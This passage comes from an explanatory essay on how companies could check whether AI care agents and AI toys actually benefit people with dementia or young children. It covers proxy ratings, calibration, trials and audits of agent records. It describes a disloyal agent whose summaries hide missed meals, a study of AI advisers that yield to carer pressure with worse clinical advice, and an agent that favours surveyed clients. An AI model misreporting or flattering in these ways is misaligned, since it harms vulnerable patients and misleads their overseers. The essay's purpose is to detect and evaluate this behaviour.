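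The company can give the misdirected agent a better target, but the disloyal one might find ways to look good on that target too. Comparing the summaries with the underlying records would catch the missing lunches. It wouldn't reveal anything wrong with agent B, whose summaries are accurate but written for the wrong person's needs.

Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested whether AI advisers give in to carers when doing so is worse for the patient. They wrote 450 cases about older adults, children and animals, based on clinical guidelines and reference materials. A simulated carer asked an AI for advice and then either followed up neutrally or kept pressing for a clinically worse option, for up to five turns. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who was spitting up milk, while still listing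 the medical objections to it.

Among the cases that each model answered well at first, GPT-5.6 Sol gave inappropriate advice by the fifth turn in 3.9% of neutral conversations and 33.9% of those with pressure. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 19.3% and 70.2%. The AI judge that rated the advice may have been too strict about conversations with pressure. In a matched sample, it found that pressure increased the rate of inappropriate advice by 47 percentage points, while two medical trainees found increases of 20 and 17.

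Pressure for the worse option raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 35.4 percentage points when it came from older patients themselves and by 33.4 when it came from an adult child. The models therefore seem to accommodate whoever is talking rather than side against patients. That would favour Helen over Ruth, because Helen does the talking.

In the cases about children, Mishra and colleagues added an instruction to put appropriate care for the patient first. Under pressure, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate fell by about 8 percentage points, to 32.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell by about 15 points, to 42.1%. The rates should have fallen further if the models had only needed to be told whom to serve. Better instructions help, but a checker can't assume that an agent will follow them when a relative objects.

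### Asking better questions

The simplest remedy is to ask the beneficiary first, even when the answer will be limited. Danny can say whether he likes the toy and what he does when it gets things wrong. Ruth can't complete a questionnaire, but she might be able to choose between two drinks or answer "Are you comfortable?" In the tests with carers, the AI advisers often skipped this step. When carers pressed for a worse option for an older adult, the advisers asked about the patient's own preferences, or suggested checking them, in 12.6% of the replies where they first gave inappropriate advice. Where the advice stayed appropriate, they did so in 17.5% of final replies.

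Existing questionnaires may also miss what an AI companion changes. In *Co‐creating an Outcome Measure for Social Robots in Dementia Care*, Martin, Teng and Robillard (2025) held ten workshops with 51 people, including people with dementia, care partners and health workers, to decide what a new questionnaire about robots should cover. The workshops were the first of three stages in developing it. A better questionnaire will help people with mild dementia more than it will help Ruth.

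Whoever asks the questions should be independent of the service. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) cites research suggesting that children can trust AI too much and find it authoritative and emotionally safe. If the toy asks Danny whether he likes it, he may say yes to please it. Even a sincere yes would only show that he enjoys the toy now, which doesn't mean it is good for him.

Proxies can give more useful answers when asked what they saw. In *Using a Robot to Address the Well-Being, Social Isolation, and Loneliness*, a care home staff member reported that a resident smiled during a video call with family, felt instant joy, and did not become agitated afterwards. Someone else could have checked the smile and the calm, but the joy was an interpretation. A form for Helen could ask how many hours she spent with Ruth, whether Ruth ate with her, and whether Ruth cried, and could offer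 "I wasn't there" as an answer. It should tell Helen to leave out anything she knows only from the agent.

Such questions leave less room for Helen's relief to affect the answers. But if she visits two days a month, she will have nothing to report about the other 28 or so, and Ruth may be most cheerful when she has visitors.

The company could also ask Helen for both her own opinion and the answer she thinks Ruth would give. If her own opinion rises by eight points after agent B starts work but her guess at Ruth's answer rises by only one, that would suggest the agent has mainly changed Helen's view. If both rise by eight, the company learns less, because Helen's relief could have raised both.

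### Correcting the proxy's rating

Calibration means measuring a proxy's error while the person can still report, then correcting for it later. If Ruth had rated her life at 36 on the QOL-AD when her dementia was mild, and Helen had rated it at 32, the company could add four points to Helen's ratings from then on.

One comparison can't show what kind of error Helen makes. She might always rate four points too low, her ratings might move only half as much as Ruth's wellbeing does, or she might have had a bad week. To tell these apart, someone would need to collect both ratings many times, including when Helen's own circumstances changed. Kinchin, who proposed these calibration periods, also wants carers to use them to practise separating what they think from what the person is experiencing. That might improve later ratings even if the numerical correction went out of date.

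The correction would probably become too small as dementia worsens. The average gap grows from 0.389 standard deviations in mild dementia to 1.277 in severe dementia, so correcting for the mild-stage gap would leave about 0.9 uncorrected at the severe stage. If scores have a standard deviation of six points, the correction would add 2.3 points and leave a gap of 5.3. Helen's own error could also have grown by more or less than the average, and the average for severe dementia is uncertain.

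Statistical linking tries to put self-reports and proxy reports on one scale. *Proxy reporting of health-related quality of life for people with dementia* (Smith, Hendriks and colleagues, 2020) did this for DEMQOL and DEMQOL-Proxy, using answers from 1,434 patients and 1,030 carers at English memory clinics. The model assumes that an answer depends on how good the rater thinks the person's life is and how easy the question is to answer favourably. For example, few carers report worries about keeping clean, so a favourable answer to that question is only weak evidence that the carer thinks the person's life is good.

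The two forms share twelve questions, which connect the two sets of answers. On the shortened forms the model uses, a patient's score of 40 converts to 59 on a common scale from 0 to 100, and a carer's score of 40 converts to 53. A carer's score of 50 also converts to 59.

This solves the problem of forms with different questions, but it doesn't seem to remove the proxy's bias. If Helen answers every question a little too gloomily, the model places her view of Ruth's life lower on the scale, and the table then gives a lower estimate of Ruth's own score. If relief raises Helen's score from 40 to 50, the converted score rises from 53 to 59, although nothing has changed for Ruth. Smith and colleagues present the converted score as an estimate of the self-report but do not report how close the estimates came to patients' actual answers.

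The patients were also much less impaired than Ruth. Clinics recruited them at their first appointment, and only about half were later diagnosed with dementia. Smith and colleagues don't know whether the link holds in severe dementia. They also left out the questions about positive emotions, which didn't fit the same scale as the rest. An agent that made Ruth more cheerful might therefore have little effect on the linked score.

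### More raters and fairer comparisons

Averaging several proxies' ratings reduces the errors that they don't share. If each proxy's error has a variance of s², the errors correlate at r and there are n proxies, then:

error variance of the average = s² × [r + (1 − r) ÷ n]

The table gives the typical size of the remaining error when each proxy is typically wrong by 10 points.

| Number of proxies | Errors correlate 0.5 | Errors correlate 0.8 |
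|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Unlimited | 7.1 | 8.9 |

A second proxy helps a little, and a fourth adds very little. If Helen and three care workers all rely on the agent's summary, their errors will correlate more strongly, so asking all four will help even less. The formula also leaves out any bias that every proxy shares. If all of them rate Ruth 10 points too low because she needs help with washing, their average will also be 10 points too low.

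One proxy who doesn't benefit from the service is therefore more useful than several who do. Danny's nursery teacher doesn't get a quiet hour from the toy. She may not notice how Danny feels at home, but his father's relief can't affect her rating unless the father talks to her about it.

A randomised trial with blinded raters would be a stronger check. The company could randomly assign families to the agent or a human coordinator and send relatives in both groups equally detailed updates. If relatives in both groups felt equally relieved and trusted their service equally, the effects of relief and trust on their ratings would cancel out when the company compared the groups. A visiting nurse who didn't know which service a family had could also rate each beneficiary.

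The trial of Kabochan shows why blinding matters. Residents' symptoms worsened after the researchers took the robot away, which suggests that it had been helping. But anyone in the home could see it was gone, and staff who missed it might have judged residents more harshly.

Even a good trial may not show how an agent affects one person, because an agent that improves wellbeing by three points on average can still harm some people. The result also applies only to the version the researchers tested, and a company may replace the underlying model several times before the trial ends. A nurse who visits Ruth for half an hour may miss the evenings when she is frightened.

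The company could also learn from clients with mild dementia who can answer for themselves. Suppose a randomised trial with 200 such clients finds that the agent raises self-reports by two points and relatives' ratings by six. If relatives' ratings normally move less than the person's wellbeing, most of the six-point rise probably came from the relatives' relief and trust. This would be a strong reason to doubt a similar rise in Helen's ratings of Ruth.

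But the agent might help the two groups in different ways. Someone with mild dementia may value choosing her own visiting times, while Ruth may need someone to notice that she is cold. An agent trained on the survey results may also learn to give better service to clients who can answer. To reduce this risk, the company should choose the sample at random and keep the agent from finding out who is in it.

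### Checking what the agent did

A checker can also examine the agent's actions without measuring wellbeing. Suppose Ruth wrote, while her dementia was mild, that she wanted a woman to help her wash, disliked visits before nine and never wanted to miss the Sunday service on the radio. The checker could compare those wishes with a year of the agent's bookings. If the agent sent a man on 40 mornings when women were available, that is evidence against the agent, even if Helen is satisfied.

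Checking the records is the best way to catch disloyalty, because they don't depend on Helen's mood. It works only if the records are accurate, so the checker should confirm some visits with the care workers instead of relying on the agent's log.

Old wishes can also be incomplete or out of date. Ruth may now enjoy early visits because she wakes at five, and whether her earlier preference should still count is partly a moral question. A checker could ask the agent to follow her recorded wishes by default and to note the evidence whenever it departs from them.

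Danny has left no such record. A checker can find out whether the toy follows his father's rules, such as stopping after an hour, but this tests the toy's loyalty to the father, which protects Danny only as far as the rules are good for him.

### What a checker could certify for Ruth

The checker could certify that care workers arrived, that Ruth received her meals and medicines, and that the agent followed her recorded wishes or gave good reasons for departing from them. They could also certify that the agent's summaries to Helen were accurate and included bad news. An independent nurse could record Ruth's weight and watch for signs of pain at different times of day, including dusk. If either got worse after the agent started, the company should investigate even if Helen's ratings rose.

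With a good randomised trial, the company could add that the agent improves blinded ratings for people with severe dementia on average. It could not certify that the agent has made Ruth herself happier. A rise of 7.6 points in Helen's DEMQOL-Proxy score wouldn't be enough to show that, even if the company corrected the score with ratings from seven years ago. In an honest certificate, the company might state that Ruth receives the care she asked for and that observers found no increase in visible distress.

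Helen's higher rating would still be worth reporting under a different label. If the agent frees up her evenings, that benefits her, and the company can measure the benefit by asking about her own life.

### What a checker could certify for Danny

Before Danny received the toy, a checker could play it recordings of children who are sad, frightened or hard to understand, and count how often it responds badly. If the family agreed, the checker could also review a sample of Danny's conversations and confirm that the toy stops when his father's rules require it.

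Someone other than his father could ask Danny what he likes and dislikes about the toy, and see whether he chooses it when other toys and people are available. That would be enough to certify that he enjoys it. A trial could show whether the toy makes children of his age happier or helps them play better with others, on average. Some families would receive the toy while others waited, and nursery teachers who didn't know which children had it would rate them.

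None of this would prove that the toy is good for Danny in the long run. When he turns five, an interviewer can start asking him the PedsQL questions without his father in the room, though his early answers may be inconsistent. His answers will probably be more reliable by age eight, but a high score then wouldn't show that the toy had helped, because nobody can know how Danny would have turned out without it.
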